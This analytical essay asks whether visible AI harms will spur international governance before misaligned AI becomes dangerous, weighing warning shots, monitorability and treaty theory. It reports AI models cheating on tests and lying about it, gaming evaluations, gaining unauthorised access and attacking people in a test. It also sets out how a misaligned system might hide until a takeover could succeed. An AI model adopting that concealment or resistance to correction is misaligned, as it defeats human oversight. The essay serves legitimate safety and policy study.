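# Will present-day AI harms lead to international governance before misaligned AI becomes dangerous?

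## The claim and the five steps it depends on

Collective governance of artificial intelligence (AI) means rules or institutions that several states adopt together, from declarations of principle to binding treaties. States have made many declarations but few binding treaties. Many people expect that to change once AI has done enough visible damage. The strongest version of their argument is that AI already causes harm, and that the harm will grow as systems become more capable, until some event is bad enough that governments can no longer leave AI to the companies that build it. Governments will then agree on joint controls, much as nuclear dangers led to arms control. On this view, because weaker systems come before stronger ones, both the event and the controls will come before anyone builds an AI system able to pursue goals nobody intended and cause an irreversible catastrophe.

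Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) at Chatham House, a policy institute in London, defend the political half of this claim in detail in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*. They describe a stalemate that better summits will not end. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and has no incentive to bind them by treaty when it could regulate them at home. China cannot accept inspections that would show outsiders its confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Smaller powers worry more about getting access to the technology than about restraining it. They argue that a crisis could break the stalemate by forcing quick decisions and weakening those who would normally veto a deal.

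However, Wilkinson and colleagues don't go as far as the strong form of the claim. They say rapid and binding international change could follow if governments and companies prepare for it, and they concede that past crises "have not reliably produced good governance". The crisis they have in mind may also be a frozen financial market or a misused autonomous weapon. So even if they are right about the politics, the resulting rules may have little to do with an AI system that escapes its developers' control.

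### Who relies on a crisis and who does not

At least one leader in the AI industry seems to be counting on a disaster to bring regulation. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Indian broadcaster NDTV (*"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*) that the head of one leading AI company thinks "the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster", because governments would then regulate. In a podcast quoted in Gardels's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Russell explained that the executive expects no effective intervention before such a disaster, and that he thinks the alternative is for governments to stay out and a much bigger, perhaps irreversible, catastrophe to come later. Russell does not name the executive, so nobody else can ask him what kind of disaster he meant or how sure he was.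 Russell himself does not recommend waiting for a disaster. In remarks to the news agency AFP carried by Fortune (2026), he called it "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private companies gamble with every human life.

A milder form of the same idea appears outside the industry. An essay in Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, offered two ways to get past the obstacles to regulating AI: change the incentives of states and companies, or wait for a crisis that makes the need for coordination clearer.

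Critics of the expectation disagree about whether misaligned AI is a danger at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think it is the main one, and their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues against building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In a companion essay, *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), they dismiss as a "fantasy" the idea that a large enough shock will bring the world to its senses. They do allow that politicians who already wanted a ban on superintelligence might use a minor AI disaster to get one, just as American officials who already wanted to topple the government of Iraq used the attacks of 11 September 2001 to do so. Like Wilkinson and colleagues, they think the outcome depends on who has prepared beforehand, but the two groups disagree about what governments would learn from an early disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares expect any clear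 disaster to come from a fairly dumb system, and they doubt that governments would draw conclusions from it about much smarter ones.

Others who fear advanced AI also want action now. Chesterman and Hall (2026) call for an international AI agency in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*. Kennedy (2026) reports in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming* that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, wants to slow AI development.

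Other critics reject the premise that AI threatens human extinction. Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, holds that the problems AI causes are widespread and multiplying but that none of them ends in extinction. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, says the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story. If they are right, governments can deal with present harms on their merits, and whether rules will come in time largely ceases to matter.

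### Misalignment and the harms of today

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. It can happen because developers train a modern system instead of writing its goals line by line. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the model's weights so that its outputs score better on a measure that only approximates what the developers want. A system scored on whether its code passes tests, for example, may learn to write good code or to cheat on the tests.

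Yudkowsky and Soares cite a variant of OpenAI's o1 model that lied during testing and tried to overwrite the weights of the model meant to succeed it. They also give the usual reply to such cases, that the behaviour appears only some of the time, in contrived laboratory settings, and that the model may just be playing a role.

That reply has some force against today's systems. The worst form of misalignment depends on capability, so it lies in the future. People can switch off or retrain a misaligned system that is weaker than they are, so it amounts to a faulty product. Russell, in the conversation that Gardels quotes, describes a "loss-of-control transition", the point at which a system is capable enough to achieve its objectives even if they conflict with ours. Hinton worries about the same thing in the interview with Kennedy, where he says a superintelligent system could easily get rid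 of people who were in the way of its goals. Long-run misalignment risk is the risk that misaligned AI becomes capable of causing a catastrophe that people cannot reverse. "Long-run" refers to that level of capability, which could be a few years away or many.

Near-term harm is the damage that AI systems cause or help cause today, such as fraud, deepfake abuse, cyberattacks and harm to chatbot users. Some chatbots flatter their users and agree with whatever they say, and Yudkowsky and Soares connect this behavior with a series of widely reported cases of psychosis and suicide. In August 2025, months after those cases, they still described this behavior as a continuing problem.

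Some near-term harms have much more to do with misalignment than others. When a criminal clones a voice to trick somebody into a bank transfer, the AI system does what its user wants, and the remedy is to catch the criminal or block the tool. The chatbot cases are closer to misalignment, because some models kept reinforcing delusions after their operators had told them not to. An even closer case is the July 2026 break-in at the software platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. A government that reacts strongly to fraud may therefore learn nothing about misalignment, but it might learn something by reacting the same way to a break-in.

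### Warning shots, near misses and fire alarms

People who expect harm to bring governance usually call the decisive event a "warning shot". According to AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?*, the phrase entered the AI safety literature in a 2019 article by the researcher Paul Christiano. Writers have since applied it to very different events. The EA Forum's *Warning shot*, an entry on an effective altruism discussion site, defines it as a global catastrophe that lowers the risk of extinction by making people more worried about later catastrophes. *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, repeats that definition, notes that it requires large-scale harm, and uses "warning sign" for any event that raises concern, harmful or not. It adds that writers use all these terms inconsistently.

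AISafety.info gives the example of an AI system that tries to break out of its safeguards but whose operators catch it before it does any harm. This is a warning shot in the broad sense, because it raises concern, but not in the narrow sense, because nobody died. The July 2026 break-in is also a warning shot only in the broad sense. Someone who says the world has already ignored its warning shots and someone who says none has happened yet may therefore be looking at the same events.

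*What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?* (Kokotajlo, 2020) defines a warning shot only by its effect on people, as an event that makes a substantial fraction of the people who matter, such as governments and AI researchers, substantially more worried about existential risk from AI. The problem is that warning shots then change minds by definition, so an alarming event that everybody ignores does not count. A more useful definition lies between the extremes and treats a warning shot as an event short of a global catastrophe that makes an extreme future risk credible to the public or to governments. This definition does not require mass death, and it leaves open whether anyone acts.

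A near miss is an event that could have ended in disaster but did not. It is a warning shot only if people take it as a warning. People outside a company get no warning from a near miss that the company keeps secret, and they may take a public one as evidence that the safeguards work.

The term "fire alarm" comes from Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), which draws on an experiment in which groups of students sat still while their room filled with smoke. In Grace's (2021) restatement, a real fire alarm mainly gives people permission to act. Everyone knows that everyone else knows about the danger, so leaving the building is no longer embarrassing. An AI fire alarm would be a development that did the same for worry about advanced AI. AISafety.info's *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* points out that it need not involve any damage or misbehaviour and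 could be a striking new ability.

### The five steps

Five steps must succeed for present harms to produce governance that averts a catastrophe from misaligned AI, and any one of them can fail even if the other four succeed.

1. A visible harm comes early enough. Harm might instead build up so gradually that no single event stands out, or the first unmistakable sign of misalignment might be the catastrophe itself. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a superintelligent system would not make a clumsy first attempt that people could survive and learn from.

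2. People attribute the harm to AI. A terrorist might use AI to design a pathogen and leave no trace of having done so. Researchers still dispute whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory, and the part a chatbot played in an outbreak could be harder to establish than that. Blame can also settle on the criminal who used the system or the company that was careless with it, and leave the technology out.

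3. States respond jointly. Each government may pass its own law or do nothing, and a frightened government may decide that it needs to reach powerful AI before its rivals do. The positions of the United States and China that Wilkinson and colleagues describe would still be there on the morning after a disaster.

4. The response restrains misaligned AI. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI-assisted biological attack after which the companies argue that the real danger was the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build an AI for pandemic defence. States could agree on that quickly and sincerely, and the agreement would speed up the development of the systems that worry Yudkowsky and Soares.

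5. The response takes effect in time. Negotiation, ratification and the training of inspectors take years. The deadline may also fall earlier than the catastrophe. Russell, again in Gardels, points to the moment when the time left before loss of control becomes shorter than the time needed to learn how to control such systems, and says that most people he talks to think it has passed. An agreement signed after that moment would have to stop or slow development, because safety research alone could no longer catch up.

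The five steps together are less likely than any one of them. For illustration, if each step has an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones have held, the whole sequence has about a 33% chance (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). But harms recur, so the sequence has more than one chance to succeed. Conditions that favor one step can also make another less likely. Weak systems cause harms early, while there is still time to act, but those harms provide little evidence about misalignment. A failure that showed misalignment beyond dispute would probably require a more capable system, which would leave less time to act.

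### The test of fit

Nuclear arms control, the usual model for what should follow, restricts states in several ways. Test bans prohibit nuclear explosions, either in certain environments or everywhere. The Non-Proliferation Treaty commits states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them, and the five recognised nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament. Agreements between the United States and Russia have limited their arsenals; the New START treaty capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. All of these restrictions rely on verification, or checks that each party is complying. International inspectors account for the nuclear material in civilian plants, American and Russian inspectors have visited each other's bases, and satellites and seismic stations allow monitoring from a distance.

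Most of these rules apply to making, testing and holding the weapons, and they take effect before anyone fires one. Rules on AI may lack both features. Fit is the extent to which a response to a near-term harm also reduces long-run misalignment risk. An agreement has fit if it meets four conditions. First, it covers how companies and governments develop powerful systems as well as how people use them, because a misaligned system can do damage from inside the laboratory, before anyone sells it. Second, it binds the states that host the leading developers, currently the United States and China. Third, the parties can verify it. Fourth, it takes effect before harm occurs, because nobody could enforce penalties after an irreversible catastrophe.

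If every state signed a treaty against deepfake pornography and enforced it well, it would protect a great many people, but it would still fall short because it would govern only what users do with finished systems. A treaty that let outside inspectors approve or refuse the training of the largest models would meet all four conditions, provided the inspectors had access. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, most existing efforts stop at transparency, risk classification or voluntary restraint, and few try to constrain the development of the most capable systems.

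Verification looks especially difficult, because regulators mostly depend on what developers choose to tell them. Wilkinson and colleagues say the European Union set aside €1 billion to enforce and implement its AI Act, and cite an industry estimate of $527 billion in capital spending by the largest cloud companies in 2026. Among the measures they want governments to have ready before a crisis, controls built into AI chips could take effect early, during development. Protocols for shutting down a model work only after something has gone wrong, which is too late if the model can already resist them.

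## Theory: would misaligned AI give early warning?

The first of the five steps requires a visible harm that comes early enough to act on. Fraud and deepfakes are already such harms, but it is harder to predict whether misaligned systems will fail in public while people can still stop them. Nobody has yet observed an AI system capable of causing an irreversible catastrophe, so both sides reason from assumptions about how such systems would develop and behave. Their arguments help identify which assumptions lead to a warning, but not how likely a warning is or whether governments would respond to it.

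### The case for expecting a warning

The optimistic argument is based on the uneven abilities of AI. A model can be brilliant at mathematics but poor at predicting how a police force or a cloud provider's billing department will react. Taking control away from people would require many skills at once, and weakness in any one of them could make the attempt fail. An uneven system may also misjudge its own abilities and so not know that it was about to fail.

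The argument also relies on the fact that customers run huge numbers of AI systems for very different jobs, and that developers replace their models every few months. A misaligned system that expects to be replaced has a reason to act soon, because its successor may have different goals. If many systems are waiting for the right moment, the most overconfident one will act first.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 misaligned systems each estimate how long they must prepare before they can overcome human opposition, and each acts when that time is up. The true answer is ten years, and their estimates are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of two years. The lowest of the 100 estimates is on average about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, so the first attempt comes after roughly five years (10 − 2.5 × 2), when the system is half prepared. With only three systems,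 the first attempt comes after a little more than eight years.

On these assumptions, a flawed system acts too soon and fails. Very fast progress could change this result, because a later model that needs only a year of preparation might overtake an earlier one that is still waiting. The argument also depends on people seeing the failure and recognising it as more than a malfunction, which uneven abilities and large numbers do not guarantee.

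### The case for expecting silence

A misaligned system that can plan has a reason to behave well until it is strong enough to succeed by misbehaving. If it acts now and fails, people will switch it off or retrain it before it can achieve its goals. Let *p*₁ be its chance of success if it acts now, *p*₂ its chance if it waits until it is stronger, and *s* the chance that it survives the wait with its goals intact. If its goals depend only on eventual success, it should act now only if *p*₁ > *s* × *p*₂. If *p*₁ is 1%, *p*₂ is 90% and *s* is 50%, waiting gives it a 45% chance of success. Even if *s* were only 5%, waiting would give it a 4.5% chance, which is still better than acting now.

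An overconfident system would make the same calculation but overestimate its chance of success, and so decide to act too early. The two arguments are therefore compatible. Systems that plan well wait, so the failures that people see come from systems that are weaker than the dangerous ones or different in kind. Developers might fix all of those failures and learn very little about a system that was good at waiting.

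Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Will there be warning shots?* that there may be no unmistakably alarming behaviour while AI systems are still too weak to be dangerous, because an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet. They also doubt that developers learn much from the failures they do see. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers worked out the probable causes and rebuilt the spacecraft. AI developers mostly retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it. If the behaviour is deception, this retraining removes the deception that developers can detect and may leave the rest.

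However, the argument from waiting holds only if the system can keep the same goals for months, understand its own situation and pretend to be aligned in every conversation. A model whose apparent goals change with the wording of a request has no long-term plan that waiting would protect.

### Hubinger and his critics

*Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* (2020), by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, gives another reason to expect no early warning. Hubinger expected the first advanced AI systems to be much alike. Training such a system costs far more than running it, so most organisations would buy or copy an existing one, and competitors who trained their own would follow a training method that had already worked. Either nearly all of these systems would then be aligned, or nearly none would. If the first one behaved well during training in order to pursue other goals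 later, and its developers missed this deception, every copy would have the same flaw. The copies could coordinate and turn on people at the same moment, so no single system would rebel early and alert people to the danger.

Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, objected that this assumes a sudden jump in capability, with the world's AI systems collectively going straight from barely deceiving anyone to carrying out a coordinated revolt. If abilities grow gradually, Shah argued, some systems will try to deceive people, do it poorly and get caught. One might bungle its plan. Another might knowingly try a weak plan because its developers are about to replace it. A researcher might also demonstrate the deception before it does any harm.

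Daniel Kokotajlo replied that misaligned AI could give no warning even if its abilities grow gradually. He distinguished the ability to take over the world from the abilities to deceive people and to judge whether a takeover would succeed. If AI systems develop the last two first, none will attempt a takeover until it is ready, and the first attempt will succeed. He compared this to a crew planning a mutiny. The sailors keep quiet until enough of them have joined, so the captain gets no warning even though nothing about the crew has changed suddenly.

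Shah accepted that the world might never see a failed takeover before a successful one. He didn't think this mattered much, because the warnings he had in mind were smaller deceptions, such as an AI tricking a chief executive into handing over the company's money. He pointed out that people constantly deceive each other without waiting until they can take over the world, and that this is common knowledge. Kokotajlo replied that the executive would find out and shut the system down, which gives the system a reason not to try. He expected some minor cases anyway, but doubted that they would make institutions much more careful. Hubinger still expected no warning of deception by default, which Shah still thought implausible without a jump in AI capabilities.

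Kokotajlo's argument about takeover attempts is stronger than Shah's, provided that the abilities arrive in the order he describes. The record since 2020 supports Shah on small deceptions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in 2026. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

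The participants also disagreed about how alike the systems would be. Shah expected them to use similar algorithms but to be trained differently for different jobs. One commenter argued that rivals tend to settle on the same design, citing the fact that nearly all air forces flew biplanes in the First World War and metal monoplanes in the Second. Another mentioned that the Manhattan Project built two quite different atomic bombs that both worked.

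Similarity between AI systems makes warnings rarer but more informative. In the illustration above, 100 systems make 100 separate errors, and the worst error exposes the danger. A hundred copies of one model would mostly share a single error, so they would behave more like one system whose estimate is right on average. Copies may also find it easier to act together, although Shah noted that people are also very alike and still fail to cooperate, and that identical systems can come into conflict if each wants something for itself. But a failure in one copy is evidence about every other copy. If the systems vary, a rival developer can say, perhaps correctly, that its own product does not have the flaw.

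The research group Neo Research found that Chinese models, like other current systems, can tell when someone is testing them (reported in Constantin 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*).

### Is "warning shot" a circular idea?

Some sceptics think the debate rests on a circular idea, because a warning shot that does no lasting damage warns only people who were already worried. Others can call it a bug, and the developer can fix it and move on. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, threatened users in early 2023, some observers saw a misaligned system, but many others found it funny, and Microsoft put limits on the chatbot. People who say they will worry about AI after a warning shot may therefore never agree that one has happened.

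The best reply is to define in advance what would count as a warning shot, without referring to people's reactions. Hubinger, for example, described a warning shot for deception as a case in which a deployed model causes obvious, real-world harm because it is deceptive. Anyone can check whether that has happened without asking who was alarmed. A looser definition requires the event to make an extreme risk credible. This avoids circularity only if "credible" means that the event gives a careful observer good reason to believe in the risk, regardless of how the public reacts.

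Anyone who calls a failure a bug is predicting that the fix will hold and that later models won't repeat the failure. But models have kept cheating. In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares cited Claude models, made by the AI company Anthropic, that had cheated on coding problems. A year later, all five models in the British tests cheated. Critics can fairly object that cheating on a test is a long way from seizing power. That limits how much we can infer from the cheating, but it doesn't rule out treating it as a warning.

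### Three imagined events

Suppose that an AI agent managing a company's software rents extra servers without being asked, runs copies of itself on them, edits the logs to hide this, and gets caught when the bill arrives. The edited logs suggest that it knew nobody would have agreed. The July 2026 break-ins resemble this case in that AI agents took access that nobody had given them. People who expect early warning predict this kind of clumsy theft, while those who expect silence would answer that a better planner would have anticipated the bill. Both would be right, because the theft would show that a system can pursue resources against its owner's wishes but would reveal almost nothing about whether more capable systems were doing so unnoticed. Without the edited logs, even the first conclusion would be doubtful, since the agent might just have been careless about how it finished its task.

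Suppose researchers find an unreleased model giving false answers about its own plans. Hubinger would not call this a warning shot, because nobody has come to harm. He compared such findings to studying reactor meltdowns in a laboratory, as opposed to having Chernobyl as an example. Shah would count it if it could lead experts to agree on the danger. This may well be the best evidence of misalignment among the three events, because researchers can repeat the situation and change one detail at a time to see what the deception depends on. They might also catch a system that is biding its time, because they look for deception instead of waiting for the system to act.

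Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during an AISI test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined whether this could be dismissed because the model thought the situation was not real, which is the usual reason for dismissing laboratory findings. In reruns the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its grounds were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, and they advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says it believed it was in a simulation.

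Finally, suppose a terrorist group uses an AI model to shut down a power grid, and hundreds of people die. This event would do the most harm and get the most attention, but people would learn almost nothing about misalignment from it, because the model did what its user wanted. They would learn that the model was capable and that its safeguards had failed. Yudkowsky and Soares think that if the group had tricked the model into helping, the companies might say the trick worked only because the model was too dumb to see through it, and that the answer is smarter AI.

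In these examples, the more harm an event does, the less it reveals about misalignment. A large, failed attack by a misaligned system would be both alarming and informative, but Kokotajlo gives reason to doubt that one will ever happen.

### Would people see the failures?

The case for early warning depends on people noticing when a system goes wrong. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. At present, people and monitoring programs can often check a model's actions and read the reasoning it writes out as it works. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) describes how oversight is likely to erode unless somebody intervenes.

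By December, UK AISI's tests of new models before release indicated that several of the properties that make them monitorable were weakening, according to its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. Recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and they are better at leaving things out of it when told to. The tests explicitly told models to leave things out, so nobody knows how common such omissions are in ordinary use, the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI still considers monitoring useful, though it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

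Models also often recognise evaluations. In Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's sense that it was being tested affected a real choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for not explaining whether this made the model behave better or worse. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small, tentative experiment in which another new Anthropic model cheated in 34% of runs normally, but in only 7% when told that its behaviour was being tested. The previous version's cheating rate hardly changed.

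Recognising a test does not always make a model look safer than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) found that all six models studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for, truthfully or not, changed its behaviour a good deal. This is reassuring about models that guess the purpose wrongly, but a deceptive model capable enough to wait before misbehaving would probably guess it correctly.

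These findings weaken the case for early warning, especially from near misses and laboratory results, from which people could learn the most about misalignment. Investigators need to read a model's reasoning to tell a plan from a malfunction, and researchers need tests that the model doesn't recognize as tests. Victims can notice stolen money or a power outage without either. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has already fallen behind what AI systems can do.

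Even a real intrusion by an AI model can go unnoticed for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an early version of one Claude model gained unauthorised access to an outside system in January 2026. Anthropic found out only in August. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it.

A model's low failure rate has also become harder to interpret. When peralice first tested Fable 5.2, the model hardly cheated on most tasks. The automatic grader correctly marked a few runs as cheating, but the model's account made them look like grading errors until closer inspection showed that it had lied about the numbers in its code.

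## Theory: when a shock leads to policy, and to which policy

Even if a misaligned system fails in public and people notice, governments still have to respond together and in a way that restrains such systems. Political scientists have long asked why some disasters lead to laws and others only to hearings, and economists have asked why states so often sign weak treaties. Their theories bear on the third and fourth of the five steps. Most of these theories come from studies of American domestic politics and environmental agreements, and they are better at explaining past outcomes than predicting new ones. They can show what conditions an AI shock would need to produce such a response, but not how likely that response is.

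### Three streams and a window

The political scientist John Kingdon used 247 interviews, conducted between 1976 and 1979, to study why some subjects get the US federal government's attention and others don't. His book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three "streams" that run more or less independently. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as a problem they should fix, perhaps because a statistic changes or a disaster happens. In the policy stream, specialists draft proposals and keep the few that look feasible, affordable and acceptable to the people who must approve them. In the politics stream, elections, the public mood and pressure groups change what officials can gain by acting.

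Major change becomes possible when the three streams meet, a moment Kingdon called a policy window. Somebody usually has to bring them together. Kingdon's "policy entrepreneurs" do this by putting time and reputation into a proposal and attaching it to whatever problem comes along. Advocates of urban mass transit, for example, offered it first as a solution to traffic congestion, then to pollution, and later to energy shortages.

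The solution may therefore have to exist before the problem gets attention. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that attention often shifts suddenly to another subject before anyone has time to consider options from scratch, and that most windows close unused. According to Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, a window can close because the crisis passes, a key person leaves or no single alternative emerges. It also closes when the problem seems to have gone away, so a weak law can end the chance of a strong one.

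DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe the model as an account of policymaking under ambiguity, when people can think about the same problem in more than one way. This makes it well suited to AI. But it shares a weakness with its ancestor, the "garbage can" theory of how organisations decide. *The garbage can model* notes that the older theory explains when an agenda changes better than how or why. Once a law has passed, anyone can say that the streams met, but the model can't be used to predict which proposal will win.

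### Which events change agendas

Kingdon thought that a disaster seldom puts a subject on the agenda by itself. It usually strengthens a worry that officials already had, or matters because similar events follow. Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, tested the effect of disasters more systematically. He defined a potential focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, hits a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at the same time.

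*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland 1998) finds that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents it examined changed which issues dominated the agenda in their field. The response depended largely on who had organised beforehand. An established community of seismologists and engineers came to congressional hearings on earthquakes with proposals for prevention. Hurricanes had no comparable group, and Congress talked mostly about relief.

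Industrial accidents lead to a different kind of fight, because an organised industry has reason to limit attention to the issue while its opponents try to increase it. Environmental groups used the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 to end a long deadlock in Congress over liability for spills, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act a year later. Birkland's *After Disaster* also covers nuclear power, where two hostile camps already existed. Opponents could present an accident as proof of danger, while supporters could present it as proof that the safety systems had worked.

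Politically, AI looks more like oil or nuclear power than like earthquakes, because it has a wealthy industry, an organised opposition and no agreement on what an accident would mean. Many of today's AI harms would also not meet Birkland's definition of a focusing event. Deepfake abuse and dependence on chatbots build up one victim at a time, so they are closer to the "creeping" crises that *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change* distinguishes from fast-burning ones. They may still lead to laws, but somebody has to present the separate cases as one event.

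### An AI shock in the three streams

In a hypothetical case, a large bank uses AI agents to block fraudulent payments. Over a holiday weekend, the agents freeze the wages of two million people in several countries. When staff try to reverse the freeze, the agents revoke the staff's passwords, because the bank scores the agents on the fraud rate and releasing the money would raise it.

Within days of the shock, different groups define the problem differently, and each definition calls for a different remedy. Finance ministers see a bank that failed to test its software, consumer groups see families who can't pay the rent, and AI safety researchers see agents that resisted correction.

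Some remedies are readier than others. Financial regulators already have rules on bank outages and can extend them to AI within months. A duty to keep a manual override is cheap and easy to explain. A treaty limiting the training of powerful models would deal with the problem as researchers see it, but officials will ask who inspects, what it costs and whether China will sign. If nobody has good answers, they will turn to other remedies. Voters want something quick, and the banks would rather accept an override rule than unlimited liability. The likely result is compensation, outage reporting and an override rule, which ministers will then present as a solution to the problem.

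The treaty would have a better chance if its supporters had spent the previous few years working out those answers and persuading officials that the revoked passwords were the alarming part. Even then, collective governance needs windows to open in several capitals at once, and Kingdon built his model for one government. If Washington and Beijing each had a single six-month window, opening independently at a random time in the next five years, the chance of any overlap would be about 19% (1 − 0.9² = 0.19). A shock that frightened both governments would open both windows together, so one cross-border disaster would be more useful for a treaty than two domestic ones.

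### Why treaties are harder than laws

Unlike a national law, which can bind a company that lobbied against it, a treaty binds only the states that agree to it, and they can usually leave after giving notice. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999) that treaties therefore have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member must find it worthwhile to join and comply without a world government to make it do so.

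Cooperation between states is easy in a coordination problem, where each state wants to do whatever the others do. It is hard in a prisoners' dilemma, where all do better if everyone cooperates but each does better still by defecting. Members of an agreement can threaten to punish a defector, but punishment often hurts those who carry it out. Barrett concludes that cooperation is often hardest when it would bring the largest gains, because the temptation to free-ride is then so strong that the penalties needed to deter it are too severe to be credible.

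The number of countries matters too. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Barrett found in two different models that agreements can do little when many countries share a resource. In *A Theory of International Co-operation* (1998), he found that full cooperation can fail with only three countries or hold with 200, depending on the problem. AI has an advantage for now because two states host the leading developers, but that advantage will shrink if other countries catch up.

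AI agreements may also be harder to sustain than pollution agreements, because a state that cheats could gain a lead so large that the other side can never retaliate. Suppose two states each gain 3 units a year if both restrain AI development and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gains 5. If one cheats, both race from then on. The deal holds if δ, the weight each state gives next year relative to this year, is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. Now let *q* be the chance that cheating prevents retaliation, so that the cheat keeps collecting 5 a year. The condition becomes δ(1 − *q*) ≥ 0.5. For patient states with δ = 0.9, the deal breaks down once *q* exceeds about 44%.

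A shock could change these numbers. If it convinced both governments that whoever races will lose control of the AI, the 5 would fall below 3, and neither would have a reason to cheat as long as the other kept the deal. A cyberattack by criminals would leave the 5 unchanged. What governments learn from a shock may therefore matter more than how much it frightens them, but each must also believe that the other has learned the same thing.

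Frightened governments can also sign an agreement that changes very little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, define the depth of a treaty as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They were answering scholars who had noticed that states nearly always comply with treaties despite little enforcement, and concluded that enforcement hardly matters. Downs and colleagues reply that states can keep a perfect record by signing undemanding treaties, just as a school orchestra that rehearses less can still play few wrong notes if it chooses easier music.

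Downs and colleagues illustrate the point with a model of two countries that start with 100% tariffs. Each country needs to threaten only two periods of retaliation to support a 5% cut, but even a threat to retaliate forever supports a cut of only about 37%. Their real cases fit the pattern fairly well. SALT II, a US–Soviet arms agreement of 1979, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. Cheating was widespread under the much more ambitious Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s. When trade rules became stricter in the 1990s, governments also made it easier to punish violations. Downs and colleagues admit that the later cuts in missiles and conventional forces were deep despite weak enforcement, but they point out that the Soviet Union was collapsing at the time.

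Negotiators often seem to face a choice between treaties with many members but weak commitments and treaties with strong commitments but few members. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* attributes this prediction to Barrett. Gilligan (2004) doubts that the choice is always real, because it never came up in many important agreements. Across a large set of international agreements, monitoring and enforcement provisions do not appear to deter countries from joining, and offers of assistance encourage them to join.

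Threats can also help. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals restricts trade with countries that stay outside it. Barrett considers that threat credible because members had a selfish reason to carry it out, since production would otherwise have moved to the outsiders. A similar threat might be possible for AI, because states that limited their own developers would have reason to stop exporting advanced chips to countries that did not. But Barrett advises negotiators to work out what they can enforce before they argue about targets, and few governments can do that in the weeks after a disaster.

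### Grading possible AI shocks

A framework from August 2026 applies similar thinking to AI warning shots. It was written by advocates of an immediate halt to the development of more powerful general AI, and it counts a warning shot as successful only if it leads to effective action against superintelligence. It rates each kind of event as pass, uncertain or fail on whether the event is likely, would come early enough, would be visceral and sudden, and would surprise people enough to change their minds. It also rates whether people would attribute the event to AI, rightly or wrongly, and whether the event would turn them against further AI development, which the framework calls backlash.

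An AI-assisted pandemic would be visceral, sudden and unexpected, but it would be hard to attribute to AI. The AI company's records might show that somebody had asked for help with a pathogen, but only if the company had kept them, recognised their significance and chosen to come forward. A careful attacker could split the work between several accounts or use a model that nobody monitors. The pandemic might also come too late to lead to useful policy, because governments would be overwhelmed while AI development carried on.

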